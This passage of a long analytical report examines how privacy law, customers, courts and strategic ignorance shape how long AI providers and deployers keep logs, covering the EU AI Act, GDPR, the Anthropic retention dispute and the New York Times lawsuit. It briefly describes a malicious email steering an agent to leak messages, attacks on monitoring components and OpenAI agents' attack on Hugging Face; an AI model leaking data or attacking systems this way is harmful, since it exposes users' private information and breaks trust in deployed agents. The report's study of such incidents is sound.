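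The Omnibus also lets the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces some of the Act, order a company to retain all the data and documents the Office considers necessary to assess compliance. With some exceptions, this power covers AI systems built on a general-purpose model developed by the same company or another in its group. It also covers AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. Such an order could stop a company from deleting its logs, but it could not recover logs the company had already deleted.

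EU privacy regulators expressed concern about postponing the core rules for high-risk systems and asked lawmakers to keep delays to a minimum. They did so in a joint opinion from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions (EDPB, 2026). The announcement did not single out logging, but the postponed rules include the logging duties, so the regulators were in effect asking for those duties to start sooner.

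Official guidance on how the AI Act and the GDPR fit together is also late. The EDPB reported in October 2025 that it was preparing joint guidelines with the Commission. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won't wait for amendments*, reported that an EU official said in March 2026 the guidelines would not wait for lawmakers to finish amending the two laws. In *A view from Brussels* that June, Roccia expected a draft soon and thought the final version could follow by the end of the year. Neither body appears to have published a draft by early December.

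The guidelines may not say much about logs when they appear. Roccia quotes an EDPB legal officer who named transparency, risk assessments, bias detection and accountability as topics. Accountability could include record-keeping, and Fazlioglu (2026), in *EU AI Act*, lists traceability and security among the areas where the two laws overlap. For now, companies have to work out for themselves how the AI Act's six-month minimum fits with the GDPR's limits on storage. This supports the International Center for Law & Economics' complaint about legal uncertainty, but not necessarily its conclusion that the uncertainty greatly reduces logging.

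### Logging under the GDPR

The GDPR already applies to any AI system that processes personal data, whether or not the system is high-risk. It does not mention AI logs, but several of its provisions are hard to satisfy without records. Article 5(2), the accountability principle, requires an organization to be able to show that it follows the GDPR's rules on handling data. Article 32 requires security measures that match the risk. Under Article 33, an organization must normally report a data breach to a regulator within 72 hours of learning of it. The report must describe, where possible, what kinds of data were involved and roughly how many people were affected. The organization must also document every breach, including those it does not have to report.

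Suppose a malicious email makes the agent in the scheduling example send some of the employee's messages to a stranger. From a log of the files the agent opened, the employer might learn that it read three messages, one of them from Dr. Rossi. The employer could then notify the people concerned and describe the breach accurately. Without a log, it might have to assume that the stranger had obtained the whole mailbox. The International Center for Law & Economics notes that the EDPB's guidance on breaches includes cases in which data "was exfiltrated without leaving a trace in the logs". The center uses these cases to illustrate the risk of monitoring too little, and a privacy regulator could do the same.

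The CNIL, France's data protection authority, gave more practical advice in a 2021 recommendation on logging. It advised organizations to record who viewed, created, changed or deleted personal data, and when. It suggested keeping these logs for six months to a year in most cases, and longer where an organization can show a particular need. Six months is also the AI Act's minimum. A French company that keeps an access log for nine months can therefore point to its own regulator's advice, so its legal position is much less uncertain than the center suggests.

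But the recommendation was written for ordinary databases, and the records it describes are mostly metadata. It is less useful to a company deciding whether to store an agent's prompts, answers and reasoning, which might contain a patient's diagnosis or a private message.

In *From Rights to Runtime*, Navaie tries to narrow this gap by adding detail to the trace so that it would serve both the GDPR and the AI Act. The trace would also record each step's purpose and legal basis, and whether the system allowed the step. In one example, a travel agent sends a hotel the customer's city and dates after a software gate removes the passport number from the request. The trace shows which fields went to the hotel and that the gate intervened.

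This is a good argument for keeping some kind of log, but a weaker one for keeping everything an investigator might want. Such a trace could show that the agent sent the wrong data but omit the text that led it to do so. Navaie also suggests limiting costs by recording only a sample of low-risk events, but a sample could miss the steps that connect misuse spread over several sessions.

### Records as a legal defense

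The second part of the case is about companies that have to defend themselves. Patrick Meson, a lawyer at the bank Société Générale, argues in *The Documentation Paradox*, a July 2026 essay on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, that much of the law on corporate AI protects companies only if they can produce good records. But AI tools also create many additional records that can be used against those companies.

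One of Meson's examples is the duty of company directors in Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated. Directors can be liable if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for monitoring major risks. The essay cites *Marchand v. Barnhill*, a 2019 case in which a shareholder sued the directors of the ice cream maker Blue Bell after contaminated products had killed three people. The shareholder alleged that the directors had not tried to monitor food safety and did not know about the problem. The board's minutes showed no regular discussion of food safety, and Delaware's Supreme Court treated that as support for the claim that the directors had not tried to monitor it.

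Other laws reward companies that can show they took care. The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act, in effect since January 2026, offers a safe harbor, which protects an organization from liability if it meets stated conditions. The CLS Blue Sky Blog essay explains that a company can use this defense if it has documents showing that it followed NIST's risk management framework. The Act also protects a company that discovers its own violation through testing. This gives companies a reason to look for violations, which they may avoid doing if they have to report whatever they find.

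Most companies are unlikely to need the Texas defense, because the Act mainly prohibits intentional misuse, such as developing an AI system in order to encourage self-harm. A company that did need it could rely largely on policies, risk assessments and test results to show that it followed the framework, and would not necessarily need a log of every prompt.

Meson, by contrast, warns that keeping logs creates legal risks. When an AI notetaker attends a meeting, it can produce a recording, a transcript, a summary, a list of actions, a prompt history and several drafts, where there used to be one set of approved minutes. The transcript may contradict the minutes. If the notetaker runs while lawyers give advice, the company may lose the right to keep that advice confidential. Once litigation begins, the company may have to preserve all of these records and give them to its opponent.

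Meson therefore recommends "records minimization by design", in which a company decides in advance which record is official for each use of AI. The company would turn notetakers off by default in legal, board and personnel meetings, and delete transcripts and prompt logs on a fixed schedule unless it has a duty to preserve them. Meson warns against deleting too aggressively. A US court sanctioned Google for letting employees' chats delete automatically during a lawsuit, and financial regulators have imposed more than $2 billion in penalties since 2021 over missing business messages.

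The essay therefore supports only part of the regulators' case. It shows that companies need records to prove they acted responsibly, but the records that help them most are formal ones, such as minutes and risk assessments. Meson would delete prompt logs on schedule, even though investigators often need them to explain an AI system's behavior. This advice is based mainly on the risk of litigation, so weaker privacy rules would do little to change it.

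### What the limits protect

Privacy advocates argue that limits on logging have benefits that critics leave out. People tell chatbots about illnesses, relationships and problems at work, and a content log preserves their words. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that anyone on the internet could open. It held more than a million lines of logs, including users' chat histories and secret access keys. If DeepSeek had already deleted the older chats, they could not have been exposed.

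Monitoring software can create risks of its own. The International Center for Law & Economics cites research in which attackers exploited components that filter requests or check a model's output, and extracted private information at significantly higher rates than by attacking the model alone. The center accepts that this gives the law a reason to scrutinize broad monitoring, although it favors more security logging overall.

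In the best-known European case, the CNIL fined Amazon France Logistique, which runs Amazon's large warehouses in France, €32 million in December 2023 over its monitoring of warehouse workers. The workers carried handheld scanners that recorded each task. The CNIL objected to three measures that Amazon calculated from the scans. One flagged workers who scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one. Another recorded when a scanner was inactive for ten minutes or more, and a third recorded interruptions of between one and ten minutes. The CNIL said workers might have to justify even very short breaks.

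The CNIL also considered it excessive for Amazon to keep all of every worker's scanner data, and the statistics based on them, for 31 days. It accepted that managers needed some of the data in real time to run the warehouse and help struggling workers, but thought summaries, such as weekly figures, would be enough for planning and assessment. In December 2025, the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, reduced the fine to €15 million, so the CNIL's original decision does not settle how much monitoring French law allows.

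The case is relevant to AI logs because the scanner data contained no conversations, only metadata showing which worker performed which action and when. An employer could learn much the same from an AI agent's tool calls. If employees do most of their work through an agent, gaps between requests could show when they took breaks, even if the employer never stored a prompt.

The AI Act's six-month minimum is much longer than the 31 days a regulator found excessive, mainly because the data serve different purposes. Under European privacy law, how long a company may keep data depends on the purpose, so a company might be justified in keeping a restricted log for six months to investigate faults, but not in giving managers a month of second-by-second data on every worker. The CNIL's security guide applies the same principle to ordinary computer logs, and gives counting employees' working hours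 from them as an example of misuse. The AI Act also requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace.

The Amazon fine is weak evidence that European regulators would punish a company for keeping a security log that managers could not use to assess staff. The International Center for Law & Economics presents the fine as a sign that even operational or security reasons for monitoring may not satisfy a regulator, but the CNIL's main objections concerned productivity data. The center also accepts that limits on using security data to assess employees protect people.

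### AI uses without a logging duty

The regulators' argument is strongest for high-risk systems, where the AI Act will eventually set a minimum for logging and the GDPR will limit it. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* lists hiring, education, essential services and law enforcement among the high-risk areas. Many uses of AI fall outside them. The agent that wrote to Dr. Rossi would probably not count as high-risk, and neither would most agents that write software or handle office correspondence, but such agents can still leak health data or break into other systems.

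The GDPR's limits on storage apply in full to these systems, but the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs does not. The duty to keep data secure may require some logging, but it does not specify which of an agent's actions to record. A company that deletes its agent's prompts after a day can cite the principle of storage limitation. A regulator that considered this too soon would have to rely on the general duties of security and accountability. A company unsure whether keeping or deleting the prompts is riskier may reasonably prefer to delete them.

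Providers also have some control over whether a system counts as high-risk. A provider whose product falls within a listed area can avoid the logging duties by deciding that the product does not pose a significant risk. The Commission proposed dropping the requirement that these providers register their systems in a public database. The EDPB warned that this would encourage providers to claim exemptions they were not entitled to. Lawmakers kept the registration requirement but reduced the information providers must enter. Providers must still document the reasons for their decision, and regulators can ask to see them.

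### Rite Aid and Drizly

The Rite Aid and Drizly cases show how far the duties to monitor and to delete conflict. For several years until 2020, Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of its pharmacies to identify suspected shoplifters. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged in 2023 that the system had wrongly flagged customers and that employees then followed, searched or publicly accused some of them. According to the FTC, Rite Aid had not regularly checked the system's accuracy after introducing it and had no procedure for tracking how often it produced false matches. The settlement banned the company for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance.

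The FTC treated Rite Aid's lack of records as part of the alleged wrongdoing. Rite Aid could not defend itself by saying it did not know how often the system was wrong, because the FTC considered that it should have found out. This is close to a constructive knowledge standard. It also weakens the claim that companies benefit legally from ignorance, at least when a company uses AI on the public and a regulator later investigates. A company that expects no investigation has less reason to worry about lacking records.

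In 2020, a hacker obtained the personal data of about 2.5 million Drizly customers. The FTC alleged that Drizly had stored login details insecurely and had not monitored its network for unauthorized access. The FTC's order required Drizly to delete unneeded data, publish a schedule for deleting the rest, and collect less in future. The International Center for Law & Economics infers that keeping large volumes of security-relevant data could itself lead to enforcement.

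The case gives that inference only limited support. The FTC wanted Drizly to monitor its network more closely and keep less information about its customers. Drizly could do both, because a record of who had logged in to its database was separate from the names and addresses the database held.

That separation is harder to make with an AI agent. A log that explains why the agent forwarded a message may have to include the message itself, in which case the same text is both security evidence and personal data. A company can keep the agent's metadata for six months or a year with some confidence that European regulators will accept it. For prompts and outputs, it has to weigh the risk of deleting evidence against the risk of exposing private conversations. The joint guidelines that might help have not been published yet.

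## The argument that customers and courts, not privacy rules, drive deletion

A company may have reasons for deleting prompts that have little to do with the GDPR. The prompts may contain trade secrets that it does not want an AI provider to hold. A provider may offer deletion to win customers, and either company may want to keep fewer records that an opponent in a lawsuit could demand. If these are the main reasons, loosening privacy rules would preserve few logs. Two disputes help test this explanation. In 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to stop deleting chats because of a copyright lawsuit. In 2026, Anthropic and its business customers disagreed over whether Anthropic could store their prompts.

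### The 2026 dispute over zero data retention

Anthropic's 30-day retention rule took effect on June 9, 2026, the day the company announced Claude Fable 5. The rule applied to Fable 5 and to Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that only approved partners could use. It overrode the zero data retention agreements that some businesses had negotiated, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. These businesses could keep zero retention for older models but had to turn storage on to use the new ones. Nothing changed for people on consumer plans, because Anthropic already stored their chats. Anthropic could also keep prompts for up to two years if its systems flagged them as breaking the usage policy, Babu reported for Reuters.

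The next day, The Verge reported that Microsoft had limited its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers examined the rule. The concerns were about customer data and confidential information, according to Babu. Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees* adds that investigating flagged data could expose it to a rival company. The restriction was fairly narrow, applying to the menu of models in Microsoft's internal versions of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, according to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft tells employees to avoid Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. Employees could still choose other Claude models, which ran under zero data retention. Microsoft did not immediately comment, so the reported reasons come from The Verge's sources.

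*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* reports that many other businesses declined to use Fable 5. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models, would not run its verified tests on Fable 5 because that would have exposed its private test questions.

Forlini (2026), in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, quotes a consultant who described an "almost allergic reaction" among companies. Some executives feared that their know-how would leak to competitors, or that the AI companies would use it to build rival products. In July, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned that businesses using AI give up proprietary knowledge as well as money. Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, gave a similar warning. Microsoft and Palantir sell their own AI products, so they stood to gain if businesses became warier of OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI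 and Anthropic say they don't train their models on business customers' data without permission.

In a mid-August risk report, Anthropic predicted that its policy would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention" and could "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)", according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*.

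OpenAI did not follow Anthropic. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, published on August 19, 2026, it promised to keep offering zero retention to eligible customers of its API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models. OpenAI agreed with Anthropic that some misuse becomes visible only across several exchanges, but said it was testing a way to look for such patterns without letting its staff read the prompts. The one exception to zero retention is images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI keeps for manual review because US law requires it to report such material.

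A day later, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic would soften its rule. Anthropic gave the details at the start of September in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Customers will be able to store the data in their own cloud accounts while automated systems check it for misuse. Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention. Anthropic says it developed the plan with more than 100 customers. Consultation on that scale probably began before OpenAI's post, so Anthropic seems to have been responding to its customers as well as to a competitor.

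The change that *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) calls a reversal was only partial. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which lists models designated as recently as November 9, still gives 30-day storage as the default. The exemption is temporary and mainly covers customers' internal business applications, and Anthropic can withdraw it. Anthropic can still screen exempt customers' requests as they arrive, but it can't search a month of stored prompts for misuse spread over several sessions. For now, it has given up some of the evidence it had called essential.

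The episode is good evidence that customers can change how long a provider keeps logs. Anthropic softened its rule within three months, without any reported order from a regulator. But customers may have objected partly because of their own legal obligations, so privacy law may still have been a cause.

### The New York Times lawsuit

A provider's opponents in court can also demand its stored logs. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that the company had copied millions of articles without permission to build ChatGPT (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). The Times and other publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs because these could show how often it repeated their articles to users.

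OpenAI normally erases a chat within 30 days after the user deletes it, and it removes API customers' prompts from its logs after 30 days. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to keep all output logs "that would otherwise be deleted" until further notice. The order covered data that users had asked OpenAI to delete or had a legal right to have erased, according to *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, 2025). In effect, the court created a duty to keep records, which conflicted with the duty to delete data on time.

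According to OpenAI's chief operating officer (Lightcap (2025), in *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands*), the order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and businesses on the ordinary API. API customers with zero data retention were exempt because OpenAI had never stored their prompts and answers. OpenAI could store ChatGPT Enterprise chats for as long as the customer's administrators chose, but the judge made clear at a hearing on May 27 that the order excluded them.

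The order gave businesses a practical reason to ask for zero retention. It required OpenAI to keep ordinary API customers' prompts for months, instead of deleting them after 30 days, because of a lawsuit in which those customers had no part. However, OpenAI already offered zero retention before the order, so the order can't explain why it introduced the option. OpenAI does not appear to have published how many customers switched to zero retention afterwards.

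In October 2025, the court approved an agreement between the two sides that ended OpenAI's duty to keep new logs as of September 26. OpenAI still had to keep most of what it had already set aside, and to preserve data from certain listed accounts. The agreement excluded requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK to comply with privacy law. Privacy law therefore reduced what OpenAI had to keep, but only after months of litigation. Maatman and colleagues, lawyers at Duane Morris, conclude that courts won't accept a conflict with privacy law as a sufficient excuse for deleting possible evidence.

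The publishers also wanted chats that OpenAI already held. OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* that the Times demanded 1.4 billion of them in May 2025. In a court filing, the publishers say they asked for a sample of 120 million and then accepted OpenAI's proposal of 20 million (News Plaintiffs, 2026). OpenAI drew the sample at random from chats between December 2022 and November 2024. The sample excluded business and API customers' data, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025).

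OpenAI removed identifying details from the 20 million chats but objected to handing them all over, and proposed searching them for conversations that involved the publishers' work instead. Judge Wang rejected this proposal and ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample. On January 5, 2026, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order and rejected the argument that it would invade users' privacy, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

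By then, OpenAI had delivered a version with more than 19 billion redactions. Judge Wang called the data "unusable", and OpenAI supplied a less redacted version later that month. In March, she ordered it to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

In July 2026, the publishers asked the court to penalize OpenAI for deleting billions of conversations after the Times sued. They allege that OpenAI kept deleting chats even after the May 2025 order, including more than a million that the publishers had selected for the sample. They want the court to find that ChatGPT's logs show, or would have shown, substantial copying of their articles.

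OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false" (O'Brien and Noveck, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). In August it told the court that the publishers had mischaracterized events and were objecting to routine practices (Mealey's, *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion*, 2026). The court does not appear to have ruled on the sanctions request. In early November, the parties were also still waiting for a ruling on whether OpenAI's use of the articles was lawful.

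Once a lawsuit begins, a company that deletes its logs may have to persuade a judge that it wasn't destroying evidence. A cautious lawyer might therefore recommend short retention from the start, since a company can't hand over logs it never stored. But OpenAI had said it would return to its standard retention practices if it defeated the order, and it mentioned no shorter periods when it announced that the order had ended. The case shows that lawsuits can affect stored logs, but it doesn't show that this lawsuit led OpenAI to store less.

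The OpenAI case also shows why a company's stated reasons can be hard to interpret. OpenAI defended deletion as a way to protect its users' privacy, but it also had an interest in limiting the evidence against it. In one ruling, Judge Wang asked why OpenAI had spent time and money de-identifying all 20 million chats if it never intended to hand them over, and suggested that the de-identification might have been a tactic. Both motives could have been genuine, and a public statement about privacy can't show how much each one mattered.

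### Which objections come from privacy law?

In the 2026 dispute, some customers did object on legal grounds. Willing overstates those grounds in writing that financial institutions, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt Anthropic's new models because storing proprietary data would violate the GDPR and other privacy frameworks. The GDPR protects information about people, so it doesn't apply to a secret formula or unreleased software as such. It also doesn't generally ban storing personal data for 30 days. OpenAI keeps ordinary API customers' prompts for about that long, and the CNIL suggested keeping access logs for at least six months. Storing particular data for 30 days might still be unlawful, but a company would need a more specific reason to object.

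Privacy law can have more influence through contracts. Suppose a European company runs payroll for other businesses and uses Claude to answer their employees' questions. Under Article 28 of the GDPR, the payroll company needs its clients' authorization to have another company process the employees' data, and it must bind that company to the same data protection duties. Anthropic processes the data even if it stores nothing, so zero retention doesn't remove these requirements. But a client may have authorized Anthropic only on condition that it deletes each prompt immediately. Storing prompts for thirty days would then breach the contract, even if the GDPR would have allowed it.

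Anthropic's customers similarly told it that adding another vendor that stores their data means notifying all their own customers and updating contracts. Privacy law is one reason such contracts exist, but loosening the law would not change them. The payroll company would still have to renegotiate with each client, and some clients might insist on immediate deletion because they prefer it.

Other legal objections have little to do with data protection. Some customers told Anthropic that strict rules govern who may see certain information, such as privileged legal material, non-public information and drug-safety reports. A law firm may want to keep advice about a merger away from Anthropic's reviewers even if the advice names no one. Drug-safety reports also involve data protection because they can contain patients' health data. Customers also worried that Anthropic's monitoring might not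 meet their regulators' standards.

The table groups the main objections by source. The last column gives a judgment on each one, because no one appears to have tested what customers would do under different rules.

| Objection to storage by the provider | Where it comes from | Would looser privacy law remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| A new company holding personal data requires notices and contract changes | Contracts, partly because of privacy law | In part, once the contracts change |
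| Only authorized people may see legal advice or non-public information | Professional secrecy and rules for particular industries | Mostly not |
| The provider's monitoring may not meet a regulator's standards | Rules for particular industries, some of which protect privacy | In part |
| Customers have received a promise of confidentiality | Business reputation and contracts, sometimes privacy law | Only where the law led to the promise |
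| Prompts could reveal code, plans or methods to a competitor | Commercial interest | No |
| Private test questions could leak | The need to keep a test secret | No |

The AI companies' explanations combine several of these reasons. OpenAI says that protecting customers' information is essential for meeting regulatory obligations, keeping customers' trust and preserving their competitive advantage. Only the first reason is clearly legal, and it need not involve privacy law. Anthropic says its alternative is for organizations whose "privacy or regulatory obligations" make storage by Anthropic difficult. A business that only wants to protect its source code might therefore have a better chance of getting an exemption if it cites a regulation.

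Microsoft's objection is equally hard to classify. Its reported concern about customer data could come from privacy law, contracts or a wish not to lose customers. The concern about confidential information is more clearly commercial, especially if Microsoft regarded Anthropic as a rival. Microsoft has not published its lawyers' analysis.

Customers' reactions to Anthropic's alternative may be better evidence of their motives than these stated reasons. A bank that stores a month of prompts in its own cloud account takes on the duties of holding them and may have to hand them over in a lawsuit. A bank that mainly wanted to avoid such duties should be reluctant to do this, yet Wells Fargo welcomed the plan. Its security chief, Munish Kumar Sharma, said the plan gave the bank "exactly what we asked for", with logs in an environment that it manages and under its own encryption keys, according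 to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*.

This suggests that some customers objected mainly to another company holding their data and were willing to accept the legal duties of holding it themselves. But the statements come from Anthropic's announcement, and a company promoting a product is unlikely to include customers who wanted no logs at all. Some customers may also have accepted the plan only to get access to the newest models.

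Storing logs with the customer could change who can obtain them through a lawsuit. Someone suing the bank could still demand them from the bank. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, neither company has addressed whether someone suing the AI company could obtain logs stored on a customer's servers. If they couldn't, the arrangement would protect the AI company from a demand like the Times', but the customer would take on more of the risk.

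Outsiders can't tell from the public record how common each objection is. Neither company has said how many customers cited privacy law, how many cited trade secrets, or how many accepted 30-day storage without complaint. The contracts are mostly private, so outsiders can't check whether they forbid storage or whether a privacy law required the clause. Businesses that fear lawsuits have little reason to say so publicly, because an opponent could quote the statement in court. That the published comments don't mention litigation is therefore weak evidence that customers weren't worried about it.

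Zero retention at the provider also doesn't show what the customer keeps. OpenAI expects customers to investigate its alerts using information in their own systems, so it assumes they have some. A bank might keep every prompt for years while its AI provider keeps none. A small company with the same agreement might have no logging software, in which case an investigator might find no record of what its agent did.

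## Whether people and firms avoid knowledge that would bind them

Strategic ignorance means deliberately avoiding available information because having it would create an obligation, a cost or blame. It differs from the case of a small company that has no record of what its AI agent did because nobody thought to buy logging software. Economic theory explains why a firm that must disclose its test results might choose not to test, and experiments show that many people avoid learning how their choices affect others. There is less evidence about companies. The closest thing to a test of this at an AI company is OpenAI's response after the public learned that it had flagged a future mass shooter's account and not told the police.

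### Experiments on avoiding information

Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang published the best-known experiment in 2007, in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*. In the basic version, one player chose between getting $6 while an anonymous partner got $1, and a split that gave them $5 each. Of the 19 players who chose, 14 (74%) gave up a dollar so that their partner would get $5.

In a second version, the choosers still earned $6 from A and $5 from B, but they did not know what their partner would get. There was an even chance that the partner's payments were the same as before or swapped.

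| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Chooser | $6 | $5 |
| Partner, if the payments are as before | $1 | $5 |
| Partner, if the payments are reversed | $5 | $1 |

The chooser could click a button, for free, to find out which row applied. Anyone who wanted to treat the partner well had a good reason to click, because A was better for both players if the payments were reversed. Yet 14 of the 32 choosers (44%) did not click. In the 16 games where A hurt the partner, only 6 choosers (38%) picked B, about half the rate in the basic version. Apparently, some people would have been generous if they had known which row applied, but preferred not to find out.

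The experiment was small, but others have repeated it many times. Linh Vu and colleagues combined the results in *Ignorance by Choice*, a 2023 meta-analysis of 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants. On average, 40% of participants avoided information about how their choice would affect someone else. Generous choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid the information than when the experimenters gave it to them.

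Vu and colleagues also found that people who chose to learn the consequences were about 7 points more generous than people who received the information automatically. This suggests that people who already intend to be generous are more likely to look. Comparisons of AI companies could be misleading for a similar reason. If companies with detailed logs had fewer incidents, that might be because careful companies are more likely to keep such logs.

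The 40% figure doesn't directly apply to companies. The participants were individuals playing for small sums, and those who stayed ignorant gave up nothing they needed. A company that switches off its agent's logs loses a way to find faults. Its decision also involves several people, such as an engineer who wants the logs and a lawyer who would rather not have them. Most participants did look, even though nobody would have penalized them for staying ignorant.

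Teichman, Talley and colleagues point out in *Institutions Promoting or Countering Deliberate Ignorance* that an organization can be deliberately ignorant even though some of its members know the facts. It can avoid creating information, destroy it later, or keep it from particular people. For an AI agent, that could mean switching off logging, deleting the logs after a day, or keeping them from the managers who would have to report an incident. In the last case, an investigator could still recover the evidence.

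Such arrangements don't show why the parties made them. Teichman and colleagues cite a model agreement for corporate acquisitions that protects the seller's secrets. If the deal fails, the would-be buyer has 30 days to return or destroy the confidential material it received. A customer may likewise want to protect its own secrets with a zero data retention contract, under which the AI provider doesn't keep the customer's prompts.

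But the people who later need the information may have had no say in the contract. In Germany, sperm donors and clinics could once agree to delete a donor's identity, so the children could not find out who their biological father was. The law now requires clinics to send donors' details to a registry, which keeps them for 110 years. A duty to keep records of AI behavior would have a similar justification, since people harmed by an AI agent are usually not parties to the contract between the provider and the deployer.

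### Written findings after a cyberattack

The best evidence that companies limit what they put on record comes from cybersecurity. In the United States, lawyers often direct the response to a cyberattack, although few are technical experts. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) cites figures showing that lawyers coordinated the response to more than 4,000 incidents in 2018. The security company CrowdStrike reported that outside lawyers directed 49% of its investigations in 2020.

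Part of the reason is legal privilege. If a company's technical staff hire an outside firm to investigate a breach, someone suing the company can probably obtain the firm's report. If a lawyer hires the investigators in order to give the company legal advice, attorney-client privilege may keep their communications confidential. A separate protection, work-product immunity, can cover documents the investigators prepare because they reasonably expect a lawsuit. Courts weigh many factors when deciding whether either protection applies, so lawyers have a reason to control the whole investigation.

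From more than 60 interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers, regulators and others, Schwarcz and colleagues found that lawyers' control of an investigation affects what the company learns. Lawyers often tell investigators not to recommend security improvements and restrict their direct contact with the client. They limit which of the client's staff can see the conclusions. They frequently refuse to share written findings with insurers, regulators or the police, because doing so might waive the protection. They increasingly tell investigators not to write a final report at all.

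*Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023), a related study, drew on 69 expert interviews, data on commercial relationships and an online workshop to check its findings. It also found that lawyers advise investigators not to write down remediation steps or produce formal reports, and it describes how insurers help put lawyers in charge. The two studies agree closely, but they share three authors, so they should not count as fully independent evidence. Interviews can show that a practice exists and why people follow it, but they are a poor guide to how many companies do so.

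The companies in these studies avoided reports but still hired investigators, who needed system logs to work out what the intruder had done. Lawyers also have less to gain from restricting logs than from restricting reports. Privilege generally protects communications about the facts, not the facts themselves, so an automatic log does not become confidential because a lawyer has read it. Deleting the log once a lawsuit is likely could bring sanctions, a risk companies avoid with reports by not writing them.

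For AI incidents, the closest parallel would be a company that keeps its agent's transcripts but tells staff not to write up what went wrong. An investigator could examine the transcripts later, but the company's own engineers might repeat the mistake in the meantime, and other companies would learn nothing. Not every company does this, as OpenAI let METR examine the records of its agents' attack on Hugging Face and publish the findings.

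The lawyers' immediate concern was litigation, so the studies don't show that privacy law discourages record-keeping. But privacy law indirectly helped create that concern. Schwarcz and colleagues explain that the first breaches companies had to announce usually involved personal information. Lawsuits were among the largest costs of these breaches, so insurers began to bring in lawyers early. The practice then spread to ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment, even though those attacks led to fewer lawsuits. This suggests that repealing a breach notification rule might not quickly change what lawyers advise, although legal protection for self-audits might.

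### Children's ages and hiring audits

US children's privacy law gives websites a more direct incentive to avoid knowledge. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act generally requires websites aimed at children to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. A website for a general audience has this duty only if it has "actual knowledge" that a user is under 13, and it does not have to investigate its visitors' ages. A general-audience site that asks for a date of birth may therefore take on duties it could have avoided by not asking.

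Microsoft's Xbox service asked users their age, and the answers became part of the FTC's case against the company. In 2023, Microsoft agreed to pay $20 million to settle allegations that it had collected further personal information, such as phone numbers, from children who had said they were under 13.

According to the FTC, YouTube told an advertising company that it had no users under 13 and did not need to comply with the law, while promoting itself to toy makers as a way to reach children. Google agreed to pay $170 million in 2019 to settle the case with the FTC and New York's attorney general. A company will find it hard to plead ignorance of information it uses to make money. A deployer that uses an agent's logs to bill customers or correct errors could hardly claim not to know what was in them.

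These cases show that when a legal duty depends on what a company knows, the company can benefit from not asking, and that regulators can sometimes overcome the defense that it didn't know. They do not show how many websites have stopped asking for ages because of the law. A site that never asks has no record of its reasons, and it may have good ones, since collecting every visitor's date of birth is intrusive and children can lie about it.

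Whether New York City's law on hiring algorithms applies depends on how an employer classifies its own software. Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers automated tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment in hiring or promotion. An employer that uses one must have an independent auditor check it each year for bias by sex, race and ethnicity, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates that it uses the tool.

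For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for these documents at 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (less than 5%) and notices from 13. The employers without a published audit did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have decided that the law did not apply because a manager made the final choice. Each employer makes that judgment itself, and an outsider can't tell from its website whether it was right.

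Weak enforcement is another explanation. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. The fine for a first violation is at most $500, which may be less than the price of an audit.

Employers may also fear what an audit would reveal. The law does not require them to stop using a tool that produces biased results, but a rejected applicant could use the published figures in a discrimination claim. Avoiding an audit for that reason would be strategic ignorance, but the missing audits are equally consistent with employers who were not deterred by a small fine. The stronger lesson is that the AI Act's logging duties could likewise produce few logs if providers wrongly classify their systems as not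 high-risk and regulators never check the reasons they document.

### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

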